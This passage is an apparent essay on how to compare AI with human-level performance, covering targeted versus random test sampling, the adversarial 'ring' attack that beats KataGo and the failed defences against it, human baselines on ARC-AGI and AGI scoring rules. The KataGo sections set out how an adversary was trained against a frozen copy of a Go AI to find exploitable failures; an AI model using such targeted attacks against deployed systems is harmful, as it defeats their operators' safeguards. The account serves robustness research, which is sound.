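Some of the 500 mistakes may be bad luck, since a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. In the extreme case, the model has a 5% chance of missing each question and would score about 95% if it retook the exam. Testers can guard against this by asking each question several times before deciding to keep it.

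A filter that keeps only the questions a model gets wrong also collects questions whose official answers are wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidate questions (2%) have wrong official answers, and the model never gives those answers. Suppose it also misses 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. The exam then has 690 questions, and 29% of them have wrong official answers. Even a model that answered every question correctly would score only 71%.

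Something like this may have happened to Humanity's Last Exam. The research lab FutureHouse concluded in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong, a finding that *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) lists in its references. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 official physics answers were incorrect or physically impossible. It checked only text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the share may differ for the rest. Nobody has shown how much of the problem comes from the filter, but when every leading model gets a question "wrong", its official answer is worth rechecking.

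### What a random sample adds

To learn how often a model fails, testers need tasks drawn at random from a stated pool. A model with failure rate *p* then passes *n* tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so if it passes all of 300 tasks, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For *n* passes and no failures, the 95% limit is roughly 3/*n*. One failure in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

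A targeted search doesn't set an upper limit on a model's failure rate, even if the model passes every task. If experts pick 300 tasks they expect the model to fail, and it fails 30, that doesn't show that its overall failure rate is 10%.

But the limit from a random sample holds only while tasks keep arriving in the same proportions. If someone can create a rare situation at will, the model may face it every time. People have beaten the best Go programs this way.

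### The ring that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. KataGo, an open-source program, is even stronger.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started with random moves and played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves so that it wouldn't simply imitate its opponent. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not inspect its internal values. Because a beginner would never beat KataGo at full strength, the adversary first trained against early, weak versions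 and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The adversary's first winning method was close to a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

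They repeated the training against this version, and the new adversary learned to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo badly misjudges whether the ring is safe. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 positions a move it is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At ten million positions, which can take over an hour a move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

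The adversary is nevertheless bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The match was not entirely fair, because the adversary was predicting Wang's moves as if Wang were KataGo. But a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, as in rock-paper-scissors.

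Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. Pelrine also beat a KataGo program that started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

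Large rings rarely arise unless a player aims for them. A commenter on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* guessed that they occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. At that rate, 300 random games would have about a 74% chance of containing none. But *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains that a player who knows the method can reliably produce one.

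People didn't find the weakness by themselves either. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Most of those players were probably trying to improve their own game rather than break KataGo's. Even so, they used it heavily for three years, far longer than the month or two that Legg would give his team, and missed a trick that an amateur could learn.

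### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 games in one test against the retrained program. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the usual kind of neural network caused the weakness. New adversaries beat every version they tested.

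| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same with more attacks added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other wins in the table all used rings.

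The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one newly trained adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same took little computing power. But a new attack usually took much less computing power than the defence it defeated. An AI that passes a test made of its old failures may therefore still fail at small variations on them.

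KataGo lost to large rings and small ones, with different shapes inside, so the failure is probably not a fluke caused by one strange sequence of moves. People find all of these variations about equally easy to handle. Even after training on many examples, KataGo seems to lack an idea that amateurs pick up quickly. Anyone who finds a failure in another AI can check it the same way, by changing the details and seeing whether the failure persists.

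KataGo has kept training since these tests, so they don't show whether today's version would lose in the same way. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. But there are reasons to expect them to be less vulnerable than most, since Go has fixed rules and few possible moves, and its programs train against an opponent and were already far better than people on average. If high average performance reliably removed weaknesses, it should have done so here.

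### Is KataGo superhuman?

Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had started to describe these programs as "typically superhuman". David Wu, who developed KataGo, called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The title *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* is blunter.

The case for calling KataGo superhuman is that it beats the best human players in ordinary games. The ring is one weakness in its otherwise very strong play, and people needed another computer to find it. KataGo is still a better source of advice on an ordinary position than a champion.

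The argument against discounting these losses is that a Go opponent is supposed to look for weaknesses. If a program loses 14 games out of 15 to a well-prepared amateur, people can beat it, whatever else it can do. It also makes little sense to dismiss the losses as rare when anyone who has learned the trick can cause them.

Even the "on average" answer depends on who the opponents are. Suppose KataGo beats everyone who doesn't know the trick and wins one game in ten against those who use it. If 1% of its opponents use the trick, it wins about 99% of its games. If 60% do, it wins 46%. KataGo's average could therefore fall because news of the trick spread, without any change in the program.

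KataGo is superhuman at judging most positions, but a person can beat it. Although it only plays Go and was never a candidate for AGI, it shows that a system can pass an average-case standard by a wide margin and still fail a worst-case one. Both results come from Go, so the choice of tasks can't explain the difference.

### People fail under targeted search too

Defenders of AI can object that people would do no better under the same treatment. Psychologists have spent more than a century finding pictures that fool nearly everyone. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Veerabadran and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that the sort of subtle image changes that mislead computer vision also influence human perception.

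The adversarial standard also covers only failures by AI at tasks people can do. A team that searched for tasks that AI can do and people can't would find plenty. The standard is still coherent, because it is meant to test whether AI can do everything people can.

The search is also unequal because KataGo's adversary could play unlimited games against a fixed version of KataGo that did not learn from earlier games, and could check how KataGo would respond to any position. Nobody has been able to do this to a human champion. If somebody could, they might well find a sequence of moves that beat the champion every time.

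Comparing AI with groups of people, as Morris and colleagues do, avoids part of the problem. A search for one person's weaknesses would always succeed, but it is harder to find a task that people in general fail. Illusions show that such tasks do exist.

The usual reply is that people learn from their failures. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after someone explains the illusion, but people learn to distrust their eyes and use a ruler. A champion who had lost two games to a ring would watch for rings in the third, and Tseng and colleagues note that even novices can easily learn how to defend. KataGo couldn't learn between games because its network stayed fixed. It could only examine more positions, which helped but didn't stop the losses. On this view, a failure counts heavily against an AI only if it persists after the AI has had a chance to learn.

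### Whether AI learns from practice

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI began to measure this kind of learning with a test called EBR-bench. An AI plays the opening of the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times in a row and can keep notes throughout. The game is obscure enough that the AI is unlikely to have memorised it. Each playthrough offers 21 objectives, and only the better of the last two playthroughs counts, so the first eight are practice.

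At first the results supported the reply. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found almost no improvement, even over 30 playthroughs. The models kept taking avoidable damage and tried few strategies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of damage a round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. Advice from an experienced player helped the models complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped them more.

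Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after practice with its score in a run of only two playthroughs, when it has to do its best at once. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting and other leading models two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou has since reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

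The human results in that comparison come from 13 people whom the test's creators recruited through their own networks. Epoch AI measured their learning as the difference between their first two playthroughs and their scored ones. The players knew that the early games didn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them and seemed to learn more than they did. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records, but if it happened, the models are even closer to people than they appear.

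The details of the set-up matter here too, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Summarising the model's history sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is as much as some models gained from practice. An outside audit also found that models' notes often contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI decided not to prompt the models to tidy their notes, because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure.

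Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts at the game by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned it because it let players avoid much of the strategy that the test was meant to measure. The ban is sensible for studying learning, but it also removed a winning strategy after an AI had found it. Anyone comparing people with AI on the new version would have to ban the card for both.

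These results make it hard to argue that people learn from practice and AI doesn't. The models' networks still don't change as they play, so a copy without the notes would start from the beginning, while a person who has learned about rings keeps the knowledge. But a developer could give the notes to every copy, so thousands could learn from one mistake.

EBR-bench also doesn't test whether an AI can learn to avoid a trap that somebody keeps changing, as the attackers who beat KataGo's defences did. Testers could find out by telling a model about a failure, letting it practise, and then giving new versions of the same task to the model and to people who had received the same help. If people soon stopped making the mistake and the model didn't, the symmetry objection would no longer apply to that failure.

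## Which people set the human level

"Humans can do this" might mean that somebody can, that at least two members of a panel did, that the median person can, or that a trained expert can. An AI may be above one of these levels and below another on the same task, so the choice between worst case and average case applies to people as well as to AI.

Suppose a translator, a bookkeeper and a programmer each score 100 at their own work and 40 at each other's.

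| | Translating | Bookkeeping | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Bookkeeper | 40 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Programmer | 40 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Median at each job | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Best at each job | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Human level here could be 40, 60 or 100. An AI that scores 70 at all three jobs beats the median at each and has a higher average than any of the three people, but at every job one of them is better than the AI. The AI therefore passes the adversarial standard on all three jobs if "people" means the median person, and fails on all three if it means the best person at each job.

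The *Levels of AGI* framework compares an AI only with adults who have the skill, so its bar would be 100 at all three jobs. Over a long list of skills, matching the median skilled adult at each one means matching a team of specialists.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. It bases this on a study in which 458 members of the public played them at a testing centre in San Francisco. (The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives the number as 486.) About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it.

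ARC Prize has released 342 of these plays, covering the 25 public games. Players finished the whole game in 145 of them, or 42%. One game, lp85, was played 54 times and finished only 15 times. If every game counts equally, the average finish rate is 45%, but the rate varies a great deal between games.

| Game | Plays | Solves | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
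| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Only six of the 25 games were solved by more than half the players. Legg's test counts only tasks that people can typically do. If "typically" means more than half the time on a first attempt, the other 19 games wouldn't qualify.

The 45% and the 100% are both correct. If ten people each have a 45% chance of solving a game, there is about a 98% chance that at least two of them will solve it. But the 100% mostly reflects how the games were selected, because ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people solved. Very hard games can still pass this rule. If only one person in ten could solve a game, there would be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers solved it.

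Many of the players who failed came close. Only two of 14 finished bp35, but at least ten got through six of its nine levels. ARC Prize's scoring formula gives partial credit for this, so a typical person's score would be higher than the solve rate suggests. The release lists how far everyone got in the five public games that had exactly ten players. Under the formula, those 50 plays could have averaged at most 67%, even with no wasted moves. The five games were also easier than most, with a solve rate of 56%. A forum user called momom2, using the technical report's graphs, guessed that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

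The private games are harder than the public ones discussed so far, so GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the private games was probably far above what a typical tester would score. It was close to what the panel achieved as a group.

### The same gap in versions 1 and 2

The human figure for version 1's hidden tasks originally came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 online crowd workers on the 800 public tasks. On average, they solved 76% of the training tasks and 64% of the harder evaluation tasks. Only about ten or twelve people tried each task, yet for 790 of the 800, at least one of them solved it.

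OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on version 1 in December 2024, well above the crowd workers' 64% and well below the two testers' scores. The comparison is rough because the three results come from different sets of tasks. Still, whether o3 had reached human level on these puzzles depended largely on which people it was compared with.

Greg Kamradt told Scientific American that the average person scored 66% on version 2 of ARC-AGI, and that the combined answers of five to ten people would include every correct one. The 66% is actually the share of attempts that succeeded. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that 407 people made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles and succeeded in 62% of them. On the puzzles included in the test, the success rate was 66%, or 75% if the results are grouped by task. An AI that scored 70% would be above human level by the 66% figure, below it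 by the 75% figure, and far below the 100% that five to ten people would reach together.

### Why ARC Prize dropped the second-best player

ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI's moves against a human baseline, which at first was the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize left out the best player so that one exceptional run would not set the baseline. Critics complained that this still compared AI with some of the best players instead of ordinary ones.

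ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records two scoring changes made on 14 April 2026: the baseline for each level became the median player, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize changed the baseline because, in at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly that could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by a very good run penalised bad luck. It raised the cap because a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score less than 100% overall. For example, a player who easily beat the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game but took 10% more moves than the baseline on the last would have scored 94% under the old cap. Under the new cap, the surplus from the first four levels raises that score to 100%.

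The change of baseline can matter much more. Suppose eight people finish a level, in 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 50, 60 and 90 moves. The baseline would rise from 24 to 40, because ARC Prize now uses the slower of the two middle players when the number is even. An AI that took 40 moves would score 36% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. In practice, ARC Prize put the combined effect of both changes at about half a percentage point. The leading models were then scoring below 1%, so they had few finished levels to rescore.

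momom2 objected that the new median includes only people who finished the level. Two people finished the last level of bp35, and the slower of them sets the baseline. That person is the second-best of the 14 who tried, so for this level the reform changed nothing. The same is true when three people finish, because the middle one is again the second-best. Five of the 25 public games had only two or three solvers. On the last levels of those games, which carry the most weight, an AI still has to match the second-best player. ARC Prize describes the baseline as "typical proficient human performance", which is fair as long as nobody overlooks the word "proficient".

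momom2 also called the contrast between people's 100% and AI's score of less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to get the result it wanted. That goes too far, because ARC Prize published its rules and the plays. Ordinary people were also far ahead of AI in March on any reasonable measure. But the contrast did exaggerate their lead by setting a panel of people against a single model. Since September the same choice has made AI's results more impressive, because Astra used fewer moves than the typical *successful* player on 96% of levels.

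### Pay, time and second chances

Human scores depend on how testers treat participants, much as AI scores depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 participants received a fixed fee for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. Some rushed, abandoning hard games to look for easier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes this to a misunderstanding of the incentives and excludes their sessions. Their behavior looks more like a sensible response to being paid per game, and excluding them probably raised the human solve rate.

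Other players may have given up. Half of all failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to finish and 30 before they had to stop. With a better reason to persist, people might have solved well over 42%, but it is hard to say how much a larger bonus would help. *ChatBench* (2025) compared a pilot study that paid a bonus for correct answers with one that did not. Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, but usually only slightly, and in many of the comparisons people were working with an AI.

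Allowing more attempts can make a larger difference. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, the average on the evaluation tasks was 48% after one attempt, 60% after two and 64% after three. About a quarter of the people working on those tasks dropped out early. Counting their missing answers as failures would lower the three-attempt average to 56%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 69%. ARC-AGI-3 allowed one attempt per game, though players could restart a level. A single attempt suits a test of how people learn something new, but it underestimates what they could do with practice.

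The human level also depends on how testers are recruited. ARC Prize's testers had to be able to get to a centre in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recruited 64 people online to play the same 25 games while thinking aloud. But all 144 of their recordings are of successful runs, so they can't show whether the San Francisco testers were typical.

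*VISTA* (2026) describes two other comparison groups. AI GameStore, a set of tests, uses the median score of 106 people recruited online, while Baby Vision, a visual test, uses 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. The Baby Vision group is close to the "well-educated adult" in the definition that Roytburg quotes. If graduates do better than other people on a task, an AI could beat the median person and still fall short of that definition.

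In a small group, one person can change the result. For *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), five people answered exam questions without help from an AI. One scored 84%, and the other four scored 57%. Another five people took a reading test, where one scored 89% and the other four scored 49%. Both top scorers beat the AI, and the researchers excluded them because the experiment needed people who knew less than the AI. Anyone who reused the remaining eight people as a human baseline would overestimate how far ahead AI was.

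Some human baselines include help from AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether an AI can build other AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a coding assistant that ran Claude Opus 4.8. On most tasks, the model alone did worse than the better of the two people. This suggests that a capable person still adds something to the model, but it doesn't show how well people would do without the model.

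*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state at least how much time the people in the human baseline had and what resources they could use. It warns that a poorly motivated or poorly equipped group makes the baseline too low, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A baseline that is too low can also make an AI look human-level before it is.

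### Which comparisons are fair

A comparison between AI and people is fair if it treats both sides alike, or if the question being asked calls for a difference.

| AI | People | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | One typical person, one attempt | Is the AI about as capable as an individual? |
| One model | A professional in each field | Could the AI do that professional's work? |
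| Several models, or many attempts | A panel | Which group can solve more? |
| One model | The best person at each task | Is there anything at which somebody still beats the AI? |

Comparing one attempt by an AI with a panel of people is a poor way to answer the first question. An AI with a 45% chance of solving each game would score about 45%, while ten people with the same ability would nearly always include the two solvers that ARC Prize requires. Testers could also give the AI ten attempts at each game and credit it if at least two succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the AI would get credit for about 98% of games. But copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten attempts by one model would probably solve fewer games than ten people. Testers could measure this difference, which would be a real advantage of human variety.

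A human score based on a majority vote measures the performance of a panel rather than an individual. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that several of the human scores in SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, came from majority votes. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. An AI that scored 90% would do better than each of the five people but still fall below the "human" score.

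Comparing one AI with the best person at each task is a demanding standard, but it makes sense if the question is whether anybody still needs human workers. An employer can hire a translator, a bookkeeper and a programmer, so an AI that replaces all three has to match each of them at their own job. Hassabis's standard, which requires an AI to match even Einstein, also belongs in this last row of the table.

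Kamradt's definition of AGI doesn't specify which humans the AI must match. Legg's uses what people typically do, which makes his test much easier to pass. This difference matters least when an AI fails at something simple. If Toby Walsh wins his bet about the eight-year-old, nearly every adult can also do the task Astra fails at, so Astra falls short of human level on it whichever people it is compared with.

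## Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

Even after testers agree on the tasks and the human baseline, they have to decide whether great strength in mathematics can make up for a terrible memory. It can if they average the scores, but not if they use the lowest one. Most of the rules people have proposed fall between these two, and which one makes sense depends on what the AI is supposed to do.

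### Ten domains, ten points each

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and 30 others published *A Definition of AGI*, which measures AI against a well-educated adult. They took its ten domains of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, divided among narrower abilities. In auditory processing, for example, an AI can earn 4 points for recognising speech, 3 for a natural voice, and 1 each for handling the sounds within words, for rhythm and for musical judgement.

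| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

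In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only these two models, so the scores say little about today's AI.

The total is an average, but an AI has to reach 100% to count as AGI, and no domain can contribute more than its ten points. An AI therefore needs full marks in every domain, so the definition sets a worst-case standard for the abilities on its list. A similar cap would change the result for System B, the uneven example that scored 180, 160, 150, 120 and 20 on five tasks. Its ordinary mean is 126, but if no task can count for more than the human level of 100, the mean drops to 84 and B is no longer human-level.

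The researchers say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short.

When the total score is below 100%, strengths can still hide weaknesses. The researchers warn that an AI could score 90% overall but zero on storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full set of scores alongside the total.

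Developers already use a model's strengths to cover its weaknesses. A model that can't store new memories can read an entire codebase at the start of each session, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. "A Definition of AGI" calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they create an illusion of generality. It also argues that feeding a model huge amounts of text is expensive and won't be enough for tasks that need context built up over days or weeks.

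An AI with poor long-term memory can work around it by keeping notes, as people do, and we don't usually consider a lawyer less competent for looking up a statute. If the workaround lets the AI do a task as well as a person with the same tools, the missing faculty affects how the AI does the task but not whether it can. Testers can check whether the workaround fails after a week by setting a task that takes longer than that.

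### From the average to the minimum

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average because an AI can make up for a missing faculty with points from other domains. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages called generalised means. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls further, the lowest score matters more, and the result approaches that score.

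| p | Name | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 126 |
| 0.5 | | 116 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 101 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 65 |
| −10 | | 23 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 20 |

The harmonic mean is low because it averages the reciprocals of the scores and then takes the reciprocal of the result. Task 5's score of 20 has a reciprocal of 0.05, nearly twice the other four reciprocals put together, so it affects the mean more than all the other scores combined. System B counts as human-level for any p down to a cutoff just below 0. It ranks above System A, which scored 105 on every task, only if p is more than about 0.13.

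Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 to get a "coherence" score, which is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Their plain averages in the same paper are 27% and 58%. The current version of *A Definition of AGI* puts GPT-5's average at 57%.

Most of the drop from 58% to 24% comes from a single zero, the one for storing memories. Any zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. That result depends heavily on the replacement value, which is arbitrary. The geometric mean would be about 39% if the replacement were 1% of full marks, and about 4% if it were a trillionth. The coherence score is less sensitive, but the 1% replacement would still raise it from 24% to about 36%.

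Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on storing memories and is otherwise the same. Its plain average would rise by three points, to 61%, while its coherence score would more than double, to about 55%. Fourati sees this as a merit because it rewards developers for fixing the worst problem. The reward is deserved if poor memory storage cripples the AI, but if the AI was already compensating by using notes, the score would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

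Fourati justifies penalising imbalance by pointing out that human abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and people who are good at one kind of test tend to be good at others. But if poor memory limits an AI's reasoning, its reasoning score should already be low, and a generalised mean with a low p penalises the same weakness again. The link between abilities in people also doesn't show that a machine's abilities must be linked.

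Fourati's other evidence is weaker. GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the model's results on the second version of ARC-AGI, where two settings scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard set of language questions. But a share of puzzles solved and an average over cognitive domains are not in the same units, and scores on a harder puzzle set would have been close to the result of a stricter formula.

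The results also depend on how finely the list divides cognition. GPT-5 scored 70% on reasoning with an ordinary average of its scores on narrower abilities. The geometric mean was 19% with the official weights and 5% with equal weights, because GPT-5 scored zero on inferring an unstated rule from feedback. A longer list gives a model more chances to score zero somewhere, so anyone who uses a geometric mean has to justify the list as well as the formula.

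### Floors and quotas

Some rules combine a minimum with an average. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) includes a test on exam questions that Hendrycks and colleagues compiled in 57 subjects. The AI must get at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. An AI could pass with 75% in ten subjects if it averaged a little over 93% in the other 47. But if it got 74% in one subject and 100% in all the rest, it would fail despite averaging above 99%.

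Metaculus's definition requires a single system to pass the exam, pass a Turing test, solve programming problems and have the robotic skill to assemble a model Ferrari. Strength in one area can't make up for failure in another, so an AI with a perfect exam score would not qualify if it couldn't assemble the car.

Marcus and Miles Brundage set the bar at eight tasks out of ten, so an AI gains nothing by doing even better on the tasks it already passes. Their rule allows two complete failures, whereas *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus also co-wrote, allows none. The two standards are less contradictory than they look, because the ten tasks include feats such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, while the paper's ten domains cover abilities that educated adults are supposed to share. A test can reasonably allow more failures when its tasks are harder than human level requires.

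The difference between these rules is easiest to see with a third system, C, which scores 95 on all five tasks. This comparison treats the Metaculus percentages as percentages of human performance.

| Rule | System A (105 on each) | System B | System C (95 on each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 100 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Minimum of at least 100 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| At least 100 on four tasks in five | Pass | Pass | Fail |
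| Minimum of 75 and mean of 90 | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Many employers would prefer C to B, since C is nearly as good as a person at everything and has no serious weakness. Only the combined rule passes C and fails B, and it does so by accepting performance slightly below human level on every task.

### When one weak step spoils the job

The best reason to penalise weaknesses is that in some jobs, one very bad step ruins the rest. The economist Michael Kremer published a model of this in 1993, which calculates a job's output by multiplying together how well each step goes. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

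In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) applies the model to AI agents. Suppose that a job has ten steps, that all of them have to succeed, and that failures are independent. If an AI completes each step 99% of the time, it completes the job 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. If one of the steps instead succeeds only 50% of the time, the AI completes the job 46% of the time, although its average success rate across the steps is still 94%.

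If the steps of a ten-step job are independent, an AI that succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them and 50% of the time on the tenth has a 46% chance of completing the job. Perfecting the nine strong steps would raise that chance to only 50%, while improving the weak step to 99% would raise it to 90%. The geometric mean of the steps' success rates suits this kind of work, because raising it to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the job. When two AIs do the same job, the one with the higher geometric mean therefore succeeds more often.

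The penalty shrinks if the AI can tell when a step has failed and try again. Three independent tries at the weak step would give it an 87.5% chance of getting through that step and an 80% chance of completing the job. The ceiling matters most for work that needs only one success in any number of attempts. Coey's example is research in which answers are easy to check, such as looking for a proof or a new material. An AI that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts.

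Where a single failure does irreversible harm, an AI's worst-case performance matters most. Coey mentions a chatbot that triggers psychosis in a user. Excellent answers on average would not make up for that harm.

### Handing the weak step to a person

Coey mainly argues that nobody has to give the whole job to an AI. An employer who can divide the work cheaply can give each step to whoever does it better, and the AI's weaknesses then stop mattering. Suppose a person succeeds at each of the ten steps 95% of the time.

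| Who does the work | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 46% |
| The person alone | 60% |
| The person does the five steps that include the weak one, and the AI does the other five | 74% |
| The person does only the weak step | 87% |

The AI is worse than the person at the job as a whole, but together they do much better than either could alone. The gain depends on how finely the work can be divided. In a messy job, the steps the AI does best are bundled with the ones it does worst, so giving the AI a bundle means accepting some of its weaknesses, and leaving the bundle with the person means giving up some of the AI's strengths. Coey expects employers to redesign jobs so that they divide more easily, since today's jobs took shape before AI.

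Handing the AI's weak steps to a person also requires knowing which steps those are. KataGo's developers could not have handed ring positions to a person before anyone knew that the program misjudged them. An AI can pick out its weak steps itself if it can detect where it is unreliable, but KataGo did not detect that it was misjudging ring positions.

Coey also warns against treating a worst-case standard as the cautious choice. By the time a very uneven AI reaches human level in its weakest ability, its average ability will be far above human level, so an observer who waits for that point will notice most of the change late.

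None of this makes the AI in the example human-level, because the 87% belongs to the AI and the person together.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

If weak steps matter as much as the O-ring model implies, AI should do much worse on whole jobs than on their parts, and it should look worse when testers demand greater reliability. Measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI agents, are relevant to the second prediction.

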